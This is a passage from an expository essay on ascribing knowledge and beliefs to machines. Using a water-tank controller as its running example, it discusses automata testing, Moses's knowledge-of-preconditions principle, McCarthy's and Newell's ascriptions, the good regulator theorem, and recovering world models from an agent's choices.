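The lower bound also depends on the assumption that the system is deterministic. A box that records each bit wrongly one time in ten will, on average, behave differently after a 0 than after a 1. But it is sometimes in the same state after either, so it never knows which it received, and the lower bound fails. Fagin and colleagues add that whether a system is deterministic may depend on how detailed its description is. A system made entirely of deterministic parts can look random if the description leaves out a component, such as a buffer that holds undelivered messages.

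If a language model's software picks tokens at random, one can still treat the system as deterministic by counting the random choices as extra inputs. The chosen tokens go back into the text the model processes, so anyone who reads the whole conversation sees the results of those choices. The assumption of a fixed starting state is a bigger problem, because different training text would have produced different weights. To apply the bounds to what a model learned in training, one has to include the training text in its input history, and someone who has only the conversation has seen just the end of that history.

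### What testing can establish

So far, the operator has had a complete account of what the box would do. In practice she has a record of what it did, and perhaps the chance to run some tests. If she can reset the box or has two copies of it, a single pair of trials can show that two input histories are inequivalent. But to conclude from the lower bound that the box knows it has received an odd number of 1s, she must show that its input history is inequivalent to every possible history with an even number of 1s, and there are infinitely many of those if the box can run for any length of time.

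Imagine a faulty box that tracks the parity and also counts its inputs. It works perfectly for 999 inputs. At the thousandth, its counter overflows and, whatever the parity, the box returns to the state it would be in after a single 1, with the lamp lit. If someone resets the box and sends it a 1, the lamp correctly comes on. But the box does not know that it has received an odd number of 1s, because it would be in the same state after a thousand 0s. From its second input onwards, it never knows the parity. Even if the fault never shows, it means that the cell includes points at which the parity is wrong.

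If the overflow instead put the box into a separate state where it jammed with the lamp on, the box would know the parity until it jammed. An observer who stopped after 999 inputs couldn't tell either faulty box from a working one.

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can send inputs to a machine and see its outputs but cannot open it. Moore proved that for any experiment, even one that uses many copies of the machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. This is because one can always build a machine that imitates the original for as long as the tests last and diverges afterwards.

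If the number of states is limited, a finite set of tests can show whether two boxes will always behave alike. Suppose the operator knows that a suspect box has at most ten states, and wants to compare it with a sound two-state box. She can imagine sorting all twelve states into two groups, those with the lamp on and those with it off. She then splits the groups according to what the lamp would show after one more input, then after two, and so on. Once an extra input fails to split any group, longer sequences won't split any either. The sorting starts with two groups and can produce at most twelve, so the splitting ends after at most ten steps. If the two boxes agree throughout every sequence of ten inputs from the start, they will always agree. There are 1,024 such sequences, which is a manageable number of trials.

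With forty states, the same method takes about 1.1 trillion trials. Cleverer methods exist, but they can still need many trials for a box with few states. A box with twenty-three states can behave exactly like a parity box unless somebody resets it and enters a particular sequence of twenty bits. A tester who has no hint of the sequence may have to try all 1,048,576 possibilities. Real machines have far more states. A controller with one kilobyte of memory can have 2 to the power of 8,192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. Because that number is finite, some finite set of tests would settle how the controller behaves, but nobody could carry them out. An operator who draws a conclusion after a few thousand trials is therefore also relying on something else, such as her knowledge of how engineers usually build controllers.

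Moore also considered an experimenter who knows a machine's design but not its current state. He described a machine with four states. For any two of them, some experiment could tell them apart, but no experiment on a single copy of the machine could always reveal its starting state. Three of the states give the same output. The input 0 distinguishes the first of these from the second but sends the first and third into the same state, while the input 1 distinguishes the first from the third but sends the first and second into the same state. Whichever input the experimenter tries first, she may lose the information she needs to identify the starting state. Moore compared this with the uncertainty principle.

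The present state is easier to find. If every pair of a machine's states is distinguishable, an experimenter who chooses each input based on earlier outputs can always find out which state the machine is in at the end of the experiment. For a machine with ten states, Moore's method needs at most 45 inputs, and Anatoly Karatsuba reduced this to 37 the following year. So an operator who had the controller's design and tested the controller from noon until five o'clock might learn its state at five, and hence what it knew then, but she might never learn what it had known at noon.

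### From actions to knowledge

Under Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle, if a condition must hold for an agent to perform an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it performs the action. An observer can therefore infer knowledge from a single action, if she knows enough about when the agent would take it. Moses's example is a cash machine that must pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Although this specification mentions only the accounts and the cash, the machine can meet it only if it knows, whenever it pays, that the customer has the money. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it must turn away even a customer who has enough money, because it can't know that she does.

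The formal version uses two definitions.

- An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. In spite of the name, this has nothing to do with awareness.
- A fact p is a *necessary condition* for an action if p is true at every point, in every history of the system, at which the agent performs the action.

The theorem is that if p is a necessary condition for a conscious action, the agent knows p whenever it performs the action. To prove it, suppose the agent performs the action at some point without knowing p. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point at which the agent is in the same local state and p is false. Because its local state determines whether it acts, it performs the action there too, which contradicts the assumption that p is a necessary condition.

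The argument resembles the one for the lower bound. The principle uses only what the machine does now, whereas behavioural equivalence also uses everything it would do later, so the lower bound can justify attributing more knowledge to a machine. But the principle does not require a fixed starting state, and the state needs to determine only this one action. The principle applies to anything with suitable states. Moses notes that if a jellyfish never stings its own flesh, the cell that fires the sting must know that it is not touching the jellyfish's own body.

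An observer also has to understand the system around the machine. In another of Moses's examples, four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest. That agent has 75, and it receives a message from its neighbour that the neighbour's value is 100. If agents report only their own numbers, the first agent does not know that 100 is the largest, because an agent further along might have 150. If each agent passes on the larger of its own number and whatever it has received from further along, the first agent knows from the same message that 100 is the largest. It can also learn this from silence if it has a clock and knows that any larger number would reach it within three ticks. If it hears nothing more by the third tick, it knows that 100 is the largest.

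The principle extends to machines that act together. Suppose that in every possible history two controllers open their valves at exactly the same moment, and only after an alarm has reached at least one of them. If these are conscious actions, each controller knows that there has been an alarm, knows that the other knows this, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. Moses calls this common knowledge, and proves that simultaneous actions always require it. He also proves a weaker requirement for actions that must happen in a fixed order. If the second controller opens its valve only after the first has, and both remember what they have done, the second must know that the first knew about the alarm.

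### Accidental regularities

In all these cases the condition has to hold in every possible history, and a record contains only a few. Suppose the operator's log shows that the controller has shut the inlet valve forty times, each time with the tank full. Her bicycle was in the shed each time too, since she cycled to work on all forty days. If she treated those days as the only possible histories, the principle would imply that whenever the controller shuts the valve, it knows that her bicycle is in the shed.

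The theorem still holds. If the valve could shut only when the bicycle was in the shed, its shutting would carry information about the bicycle. But the operator could walk to work tomorrow, and the valve would presumably still shut when the tank filled. Once she includes that history among the possible ones, having the bicycle in the shed is no longer a necessary condition for the valve to shut, and the supposed knowledge disappears.

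The log supports the claim about the tank no better than the claim about the bicycle, since both conditions held all forty times. To separate them, she has to vary one without the other. She could leave the bicycle at home, or hold the float up and drain the tank. If the valve closed even once on an empty tank, she would know that the tank doesn't have to be full for the valve to close. However many results are consistent with the claim, they can't prove that the tank must be full unless they cover every possibility or she also understands the mechanism that connects the valve to the tank.

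Random sampling can support a weaker conclusion. If the valve wrongly shut in one per cent of cases, 300 independent trials would have only about a five per cent chance of producing no errors. After 300 clean trials, the operator has good grounds to think that the error rate is below one per cent, so long as future conditions resemble those she sampled. That reliability may be all she needs before going home, but possible-history knowledge requires that no error be possible in the same state.

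Language models that choose tokens at random also fall outside the principle, because the model's state fixes the probability of each answer but not the answer itself. Answering is therefore not a conscious action in Moses's sense. He says that versions of his theorems exist for nondeterministic systems, but these would not help much, because a language model ordinarily gives every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, the model could answer "full" whatever the state of the tank, so no fact about the tank is strictly necessary for that answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, the principle applies again, and the difficulty is showing that the model would never answer "full" when the tank was not full.

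### Knowledge that nobody acts on

The principle allows us to infer knowledge from action, but a failure to act does not establish ignorance. The cash machine may know that Alice has money and still not pay her because it has run out of notes. A definition that equated knowledge with its effects on action would have trouble with such cases. Flint (2021) tried to construct such a definition in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, then rejected it.

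Flint began with a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it narrows down the satellite's position, it commits to that position and would do badly if the satellite were anywhere else. Flint suggested measuring knowledge by this growing dependence on the world being a certain way.

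Flint's test is to "kidnap" a system by suddenly changing its surroundings and seeing how much worse it performs. Suppose a computer drives a go-kart, using a camera to work out the shape of each bend in advance. As the kart enters a right-hand bend, somebody freezes the world and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The kart will take the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has already begun to turn right. A simpler kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, does equally well with or without the swap. By Flint's measure, the first kart had gathered knowledge of the bend and the second had not. A drawback is that a kart that ignored its camera after the first glimpse would score higher than one that quickly detected the swap. It would do worse on the new bend, but it would know no more about the original one.

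The test looks for inequivalent input histories, meaning histories that leave a system disposed to act differently on the same later inputs. Approaching a right-hand bend rather than a left-hand one makes such a difference to the first kart but not to the second. The test therefore detects only the kind of knowledge that falls within the lower bound. Flint also described a kart that steers by hitting walls but stores all its sensor readings on a hard drive. This kart is like the box that stores every bit, and its recordings do not count as knowledge under the test. Flint thought this was the right result.

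The ship in the previous section, which sank before anyone used its chart of the coast, persuaded him that the definition was wrong. The ship fails the test for knowledge, even though anyone aboard could have watched an accurate map take shape. His verdicts on the hard drive and the map are hard to reconcile, since neither object influences what its vehicle does. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, proposed counting the map as knowledge because we expect people nearby to be able to read maps, even before we see anyone read one. He thought that making this precise would require modelling who is around to read the map. Another commenter, John Wentworth, treated a lack of information as a constraint on action. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way, and labelling them would free him to treat them differently. On this approach, the map would give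 the ship's crew choices they would not otherwise have had, whether or not they survived to act on them.

For an observer on shore, the answer depends on which inputs could have reached the ship. If somebody could have radioed the crew to ask where the reefs were, charting the coast changed how the ship would have responded, and the lower bound covers it even if nobody ever called. If the ship had no radio and its crew had orders to hold a fixed course whatever happened, no input could have revealed what was on the map, and nobody on shore could have told the ship from one whose cartographer had left the map blank.

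## The observer's choices in ascribing knowledge

To work out what the controller knows, the waterworks operator must supply her own list of possible histories. She must also decide which parts of the waterworks belong to the controller, what the controller is trying to achieve, and which beliefs go with each of its states. If her ascription depends heavily enough on these choices, it may reveal more about her than about the controller.

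### Ascribing beliefs and goals together

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even thermostats have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. When his house became too hot upstairs, McCarthy considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water, but a valve had stuck.

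McCarthy gave criteria for judging rules that assign a whole set of beliefs to each state of a machine, rather than a test for single beliefs. The beliefs should be mostly consistent, include their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly as inputs arrive. Together with the goals the observer ascribes, they should make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational. Other things being equal, a rule that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, so a stone gets none because it never does anything. A machine believes something if every reasonably good rule assigns it that belief. For a simple thermostat, McCarthy needed only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK.

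In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the AI researcher Allen Newell similarly defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from a principle of rationality. The principle is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. This definition does not mention truth, so it is closer to a definition of belief than of knowledge. Newell thought that people can easily predict an agent's actions in this way because they can imagine having its goals, look at the same surroundings, and work out what they would do.

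Sometimes no prediction is possible. In a story by Frank Stockton that Newell discusses, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. Someone who knew everything the princess knew and wanted still could not work out which door she chose.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. He also held that the patterns that make such predictions succeed are real, even though an observer has to adopt the stance to see them.

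Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, set out to make McCarthy's and Newell's method precise. They describe an agent by its beliefs, its preferences and its decision strategy, which together determine its behaviour. An observer searches for a combination of the three that fits both the agent's behaviour and her background knowledge. Because the strategy is also unknown, the same action can fit different beliefs. If the controller shuts the valve, it may be sure that the tank is full, or it may only think this possible and follow a strategy of avoiding the worst outcome. Brafman and Tennenholtz identify a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which such a model exists. They also suggest two criteria for choosing between models that fit, and give conditions under which the criteria leave only one.

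### Every good regulator can have a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and researchers in artificial life have since built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

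The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines, each of which supplies the other's inputs.

- The agent has a set of possible states, X. A function r gives the action it takes in each state, and a function u gives its next state from its present state and the latest sensor reading.
- The environment has a set of possible states, Y. A function e takes its present state and the agent's action, and gives both its next state and the reading that the agent receives.

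At each step, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent changes in response. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, the pair (x, y) becomes (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Suppose customers draw one metre of water from the tank every minute, and the inlet valve adds two metres when it is open. The level therefore rises by a metre each minute if the valve is open and falls by a metre if it is shut. After each change, the float signals "low" at one metre or less, "middle" at two metres, and "high" at three metres or more. The controller has two states, "open" and "shut", named after what it does with the valve. A low signal puts it in the open state, a high signal puts it in the shut state, and a middle signal leaves its state unchanged.

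The observer now chooses a good set, G, which contains every pair of agent and environment states she counts as success. For example, the operator wants the level to stay between one and three metres. A biologist might instead choose a good set that concerns only the agent, such as a range of body temperatures.

The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, R. This is a non-empty part of G that the pair of machines never leaves once it is inside. Mathematicians call a set with this last property forward-closed. The tank has a regulating set of four pairs:

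| Controller | Level | Next level | Signal | Next controller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 1 m | 2 m | middle | open |
| open | 2 m | 3 m | high | shut |
| shut | 3 m | 2 m | middle | shut |
| shut | 2 m | 1 m | low | open |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. The operator's good set contains two other pairs, in which the valve is open at three metres or shut at one metre. Both lead out of the good set within a minute.

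The set R gives the observer an interpretation map, a rule that assigns beliefs to each of the agent's states. The belief assigned to state x is the set of environment states that occur with x in R:

> ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

In the open state, the controller believes that the level is one or two metres. In the shut state, it believes that the level is two or three metres.

These beliefs must also change in a reasonable way. Imagine someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes the action a, and receives the reading s. She can work out what each state in B would lead to and discard any result that would have produced a different reading. The set of states that remain is update(B, a, s). The map is consistent if, for every state x and every reading s,

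> update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

In other words, the belief assigned to the agent's next state must allow for everything that this careful reasoner would still consider possible.

Suppose the controller is in the open state, with the belief "one or two metres". A minute later the level must be two or three metres. A high signal leaves only three metres possible and puts the controller in the shut state, whose belief includes three metres. A middle signal leaves only two metres possible. The controller then stays in the open state and its belief is again "one or two metres", although the careful reasoner would now know that the level was exactly two. The condition permits this because Virgo and colleagues let agents forget information they may not need. The controller's beliefs rule out a low signal, so the condition imposes no requirement in that case.

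The theorem also requires a way to ascribe goals. For each agent state x, let φ(x) be the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in G. As the observer describes it, regulation succeeds from the agent's own point of view if the agent's beliefs are consistent in the sense just given, at least one of its states has a non-empty belief, and its beliefs in every state guarantee that its goal is met (ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x)). The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when it succeeds from its own point of view under the maps built from G and R.

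The main step of the proof shows that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. R is forward-closed if every pair (x, y) in R leads to another pair in R. By the definition of ψ, this means that whenever y is in ψ(x), the next environment state is in the belief assigned to the agent's next state. For a given x, we group these next environment states by the reading s that comes with them. The group for each s is update(ψ(x), r(x), s), and it must be contained in ψ(u(x, s)), which is the consistency condition. Each step also holds in reverse, so consistency implies that R is forward-closed.

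The rest follows from the definitions. R is non-empty exactly when some state has a non-empty belief, and R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

### The belief map as possible-history knowledge

This belief map gives the same result as the definition of knowledge in terms of histories, if the observer admits exactly the histories that start from a pair in R. The two machines are deterministic, so each pair starts one history. R is forward-closed, so no history leaves it, and every pair in R occurs in the history that starts there. The global states that occur are therefore exactly the members of R.

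Let p be a fact about the present state of the environment, such as "the level is below three metres". A machine in local state x knows p if p is true at every point where its local state is x. The environment states that occur at those points are exactly the states y for which (x, y) is in R, so the machine knows p if and only if p is true in every state in ψ(x). The belief the map assigns is therefore the strongest fact the machine knows about the present state of its environment.

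The belief is true if the actual pair is in R. The map still assigns a belief when the pair is outside R, for example because someone has sprayed water into the tank with a fire hose, but that belief may be false.

The observer's choice of R determines which histories are possible. Suppose the operator also accepts four metres. The valve can then safely be open at three metres, since the level rises to four, the controller shuts the valve, and the level falls again. The largest regulating set now has six pairs, and the belief in the open state becomes "one, two or three metres", so the controller no longer knows that the level is below three. A sensor's knowledge of rain depended in the same way on whether the garden might have a sprinkler. But the original four pairs still form a regulating set inside the larger good set. If the operator is sure that the level was one metre when the controller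 started in the open state, she can keep using those pairs, and the controller again knows that the level is below three.

Virgo and colleagues describe their approach as behavioural, but their map assigns beliefs to internal states, so outward behaviour alone does not determine the map. A second controller could respond to every sequence of signals exactly as the original does, but also record the latest signal. If it starts open at one metre with "low" recorded, it is open at one metre after a low signal and open at two after a middle one. Its state differs between these two cases, so the map built from its own regulating set gives it exact knowledge of the level. The original controller knows only that the level is one or two metres. The two controllers differ in the same way as the parity boxes in the previous section.

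### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop achieves its goal of keeping a door open by sitting in front of it. By the theorem, an observer can interpret the doorstop as having a model too. It has only one state, to which the observer assigns the belief that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set, R. Wherever the door goes next will also be in R, so the belief can stay the same. R could be very complicated, since it might describe every way people and draughts can push the door without closing it, but the belief doesn't depend on what happens to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

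They contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Her state changes with what she finds out, which depends on where she decides to look. An interpretation of her built in the same way would track her actual progress with the case. The two-state tank controller lies between the doorstop and the detective, because its belief changes, but only between two overlapping ranges.

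A theorem that also applies to doorstops does not justify Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model. Artificial creatures with no apparent model are also no longer counterexamples, because their models may be nearly trivial. But the theorem gives an observer little reason to credit a machine with interesting knowledge just because it performs well. She has to look at how the beliefs she assigns to it vary with its state, and Virgo and colleagues do not offer a measure of how much variation is enough.

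### When the observer does not know what the machine knows

The two controllers with identical behaviour show that a machine can know something without the observer knowing that it does. Engineers who study discrete-event systems, which move from one state to another as events occur, have made this distinction precise. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, consider two observers who each detect only some of the events. The first tries to work out what state the system is in. The second tries to work out what the first knows, and reaches one of three verdicts:

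- *Yes*, if the first observer has the knowledge in every history compatible with what the second has seen.
- *No*, if the first observer lacks it in every such history.
- *Undetermined*, if the first observer has it in some of these histories and lacks it in others.

In one example, a robot moves between regions with and without a radio signal. A central station detects when the robot crosses a bridge or passes a red checkpoint, and it sends a message only when it is certain that the robot can receive one. An intruder detects when the robot crosses a bridge or passes a blue checkpoint. He will intercept the message if he is certain that the station is certain the robot can receive it.

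If the robot crosses one particular bridge at the start, the station and the intruder both detect it and know that the robot has reached a region with a signal, so the message is not safe. The robot can instead take a longer route past a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one. The station detects red, bridge, red, and knows that the robot has a signal. The intruder detects only blue, then bridge. As far as he can tell, the robot may have passed a blue checkpoint, a red one and then a bridge, in which case the station would not know whether it had a signal. He therefore cannot tell whether the station knows, and the robot gets its message.

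The waterworks operator is in the same position as the intruder. If she has the controller's complete input history and a full account of its dispositions, she can use the two bounds from the previous section to reach one of the same three verdicts: yes if the lower bound covers the fact, no if the upper bound excludes it, and undetermined otherwise.

The observer cannot know that the controller knows the tank is full unless she knows it is full herself, because knowledge requires truth. But she can know that the controller knows *whether* the tank is full without knowing whether it is full herself. An operator who has gone home but understands and trusts the float may be in this position. Cui and colleagues define several of their properties this way, for instance by asking whether the first observer can tell normal states from faulty ones, whichever kind the system is in.

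Further observation may or may not remove the uncertainty. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems as they run, compares systems with a hidden fault. In one, the visible events are the same forever whether or not the fault has occurred, so an observer never finds out. In another, the fault always leads to a visible change eventually, so the observer is bound to find out, but there is no limit on how long she may have to wait.

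All these verdicts depend on the observer's model of the system. Cui and colleagues assume that the second observer has a complete description of the system and knows which events the first observer can detect. A mistaken description can lead her to a confident but wrong yes or no. A description that admits too many histories can leave her undecided about a case she should have been able to settle.

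### Are ascriptions merely relative to the observer?

Virgo and colleagues say that an observer chooses where to draw the boundary of the agent, what to interpret it as trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing so. Each choice affects what the agent knows. If a paper chart beside the original controller records every signal, the controller and chart together know the exact level, while the controller alone does not. A different good set permits different regulating sets, and a different regulating set gives different beliefs. None of these choices seems to be a property of the waterworks. A sceptic concludes that the controller has no knowledge of its own and that observers merely have ways of describing it.

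Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, argued for a view of this kind. One of his examples is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that made drawings of people standing in a garden. The program followed simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough room on the page, and never planned a drawing in full. Viewers nevertheless attributed depth to the pictures, and could easily have credited the program with knowledge of space.

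Clancey applied the same criticism to Rosenschein's circuits. The designer of such a circuit has to specify how it should correlate with the world, using terms such as "tank" and "full". Clancey argued that these terms reflect the designer's way of dividing up the world, which may change, and that compiling the specification into a circuit does not make the specification objective.

The usual reply is that observers may choose an interpretation, but the machine's dynamics limit which ones are consistent. Suppose the operator interprets the controller's open state as the belief that the level is exactly one metre, and its shut state as the belief that it is exactly three. With the valve open at one metre, the level rises to two and the float signals "middle". The controller stays open, so the interpretation still assigns it the belief that the level is one metre. But anyone who began with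 that belief and updated it correctly would now believe that the level was two. Given this description of the tank, which anyone can check by testing the valve and the float, the interpretation is inconsistent whoever proposes it.

Newell made a similar point about the levels at which engineers describe computers. Not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, so when one can, that is a fact about the circuit.

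A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Neither is *the* speed, but an observer can measure either one incorrectly. Ascriptions of knowledge are relative in the same way if there is a fact about what the machine knows once an observer has stated her choices. If the operator and a colleague disagree about whether the controller knows that the level is below three metres, they may have admitted different histories. If they have admitted the same histories, at least one of them is mistaken.

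This reply does not show that there is a single correct interpretation. Consistency is easy to achieve, since a map that assigned "the level could be anything" to both states would pass the test for any controller. Sometimes several informative interpretations are consistent too.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, studied interpretations in which beliefs are probabilities that must change according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. One of their machines receives a series of heads and tails and stores only the difference between the two counts. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the results, starting from the belief that both are equally likely. If she assumes that one coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, each extra head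 doubles the odds that the heads-biased coin is in use, so three more heads than tails means odds of 8 to 1. If she assumes three quarters and one quarter instead, each extra head triples the odds, and the same state means 27 to 1. Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule after every possible series of results, so the machine's dynamics give no reason to prefer either one.

But the machine's dynamics rule out many interpretations. The same paper shows that a finite-state machine can have a non-trivial interpretation of this kind only if some changes of state are impossible. If a machine is so noisy that any input could send it from any state to any other, no observer can consistently interpret it as learning anything from its inputs.

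McCarthy suggested that a machine believes only what every good rule assigns to it, which would restore some agreement. The two interpretations of the coin machine give different odds, but when the machine has counted more heads than tails, both assign it the belief that the coin favours heads. Ascriptions would then depend less on any one observer, though observers could still disagree about what counts as a good rule.

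Virgo and colleagues mention other ways to reduce the observer's role, such as studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or finding a numerical measure of which choices are better. Some biologists and philosophers would prioritise the goal of staying in existence. That might suit a bacterium, but it would be a strange basis for deciding what a waterworks controller knows about water.

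### Several beliefs and goals for one pattern of behaviour

To infer a system's beliefs from its actions, an observer has to assume something about its goals, and vice versa. A controller that shuts a tank's inlet valve may believe that the tank is full and want to prevent a flood, or it may believe that the tank is empty and want to keep it that way. Newell noted that observers must ascribe goals as well as knowledge, but he thought goals were stable enough to infer from behaviour.

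Stability does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a more sophisticated controller compares the harm of a flood, caused by leaving the valve open when the tank is full, with the harm of a shortage, caused by shutting it when the tank is not full. It multiplies each harm by its probability and takes the action with the lower expected harm. The table gives three possible controllers.

| Probability that the tank is full | How bad a flood is, compared with a shortage | Expected harm of leaving the valve open, compared with shutting it |
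|---|---|---|
| 90% | equally bad | 9 times as great |
| 50% | 9 times as bad | 9 times as great |
| 10% | 81 times as bad | 9 times as great |

All three controllers shut the valve. If the operator builds a drain that halves the damage from floods, the figure in the last column falls to 4.5 for each of them. If a new signal arrives that is three times as likely when the tank is full as when it is not, all three figures triple by Bayes' rule. All three controllers will make the same decisions however she varies the stakes and the evidence in these ways, so she can infer only the product of probability and importance from their choices. She cannot tell that one is nearly sure that the tank is full and another is nearly sure that it is not.

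Beliefs that rule something out are easier to detect. If a controller gives no probability to the tank being full, it will leave the valve open however bad a flood would be. No rescaling of the harms makes it behave like any controller in the table. So an agent's choices can reveal what it considers possible, which is what possible-history knowledge concerns, even when they do not reveal its degrees of confidence. But this works only if the agent cares about what happens in every case. A controller that is indifferent to floods will also leave the valve open, even if it knows that the tank is full.

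Asking the controller what it believes does not avoid the problem, because answering is another action. Under McCarthy's criteria, a machine's assertions count as its beliefs unless the observer ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. If the controller replies that the tank is full, it may believe this and want to inform the operator, or believe the opposite and want to mislead her.

An observer has even more freedom if she can choose what the machine takes its environment to be. Virgo and colleagues allow the agent's model to differ from its true environment, since an agent may be mistaken about where it is. So the operator could interpret the original two-state controller as believing that opening the valve lets water out, that "high" means one metre or less, and that "low" means three metres or more. In its open state it would then believe that the level was two or three metres, and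 it would open the valve to bring the level down. This interpretation reverses the sensible one but passes the consistency test at every step, with the same goal of keeping the level between one and three metres. The operator cannot rule it out by watching which signals lead to which actions, but she can reject it by adding her own requirement that the controller's model match the actual tank.

McCarthy expected such rival ascriptions to be rare. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, a message in an unknown cipher. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different ones unless the message is very short. He argued that if machines of practical interest allowed radically different but equally good ascriptions, we would already have noticed the same ambiguity when ascribing beliefs to people we know.

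The comparison is apt, but it shows how much the solver relies on prior knowledge. A long cryptogram has one solution because very few ciphers turn it into sensible English, and the solver already knows what sensible English looks like. Likewise, we agree about our acquaintances partly because we assume that they see the same streets as we do and want to avoid being hit by cars. The operator can make similar assumptions about a controller that engineers built to prevent floods. Virgo and colleagues hold that if it makes sense at all to ask which interpretation of a machine is correct, the question is about something outside the machine, such as what its designer intended. The operator may be able to find the designer's intention in the manual.

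## Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

If the operator could tell the controller what to aim for, she would not have to infer both its goals and its beliefs from the same actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in that case, the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine a model of its environment. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and earlier methods infer a goal from a policy and a model. The new result covers the remaining case, inferring a model from goals and a policy.

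A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action for each history and goal. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to take the environment from one state to another. For a water tank, it describes how the water level responds to the valve, but not how full the tank is at the moment.

### Depth and failure rate

Suppose the inlet valve is old and sometimes sticks. When the controller signals it to shut, it shuts with some probability P, which the operator does not know. She has a new controller that accepts typed goals, and she wants to find out whether it has learned how reliable the valve is.

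The simplest goals in the theorem require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The observer can put these in a sequence that the agent must complete in order. She can also offer several sequences and accept any of them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

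The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy has. If the best policy would achieve a goal 10% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 8% of the time. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, though it may still fail often at hard goals.

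### Betting on the valve

To estimate P, the operator gives the controller a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways.

- It lights a green lamp, then orders the open valve to shut on 100 separate occasions, and the valve obeys at most k times.
- It lights a red lamp, then does the same, and the valve obeys more than k times.

The controller can't change how often the valve obeys, so its only real decision is whether to light the red lamp, betting that the valve will obey more than k times, or the green lamp, betting on at most k. It lights the lamp as its first action, so the operator learns its bet without waiting for the hundred trials. She repeats the question for each k from 0 to 100. An optimal controller lights red when k is small and switches to green when k reaches the median number of times the valve would obey. If P is 0.7, it switches at 70, and the operator estimates P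 as 70/100.

A less capable controller may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.2, it can light the green lamp only if "at most k" is at least 80 per cent as likely as "more than k", and the reverse holds for the red lamp. If P is 0.7, it must switch at 69, 70 or 71.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let m be the number of trials, and suppose the controller lights the red lamp at k − 1 and the green lamp at k. Then the valve must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of obeying k times or more, and at least the same probability of obeying k times or fewer. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a probability distribution can lie far from its average, k must be within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average, mP. Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate of P. The lamp is one sub-goal and each trial adds two (ordering the open valve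 to shut, then getting the required result), so m is (n − 1)/2. The theorem is therefore:

> error in P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent and 100 trials, n is 201 and δ is 0. If P is 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/200), which is 0.05. If P is 0.01, the bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. The bound is often pessimistic, since an optimal agent always switches within one of the average, but rare events remain a difficulty. An optimal controller would always light the green lamp whether the valve never obeyed or obeyed one order in 200. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent of limited ability need not learn about rare transitions.

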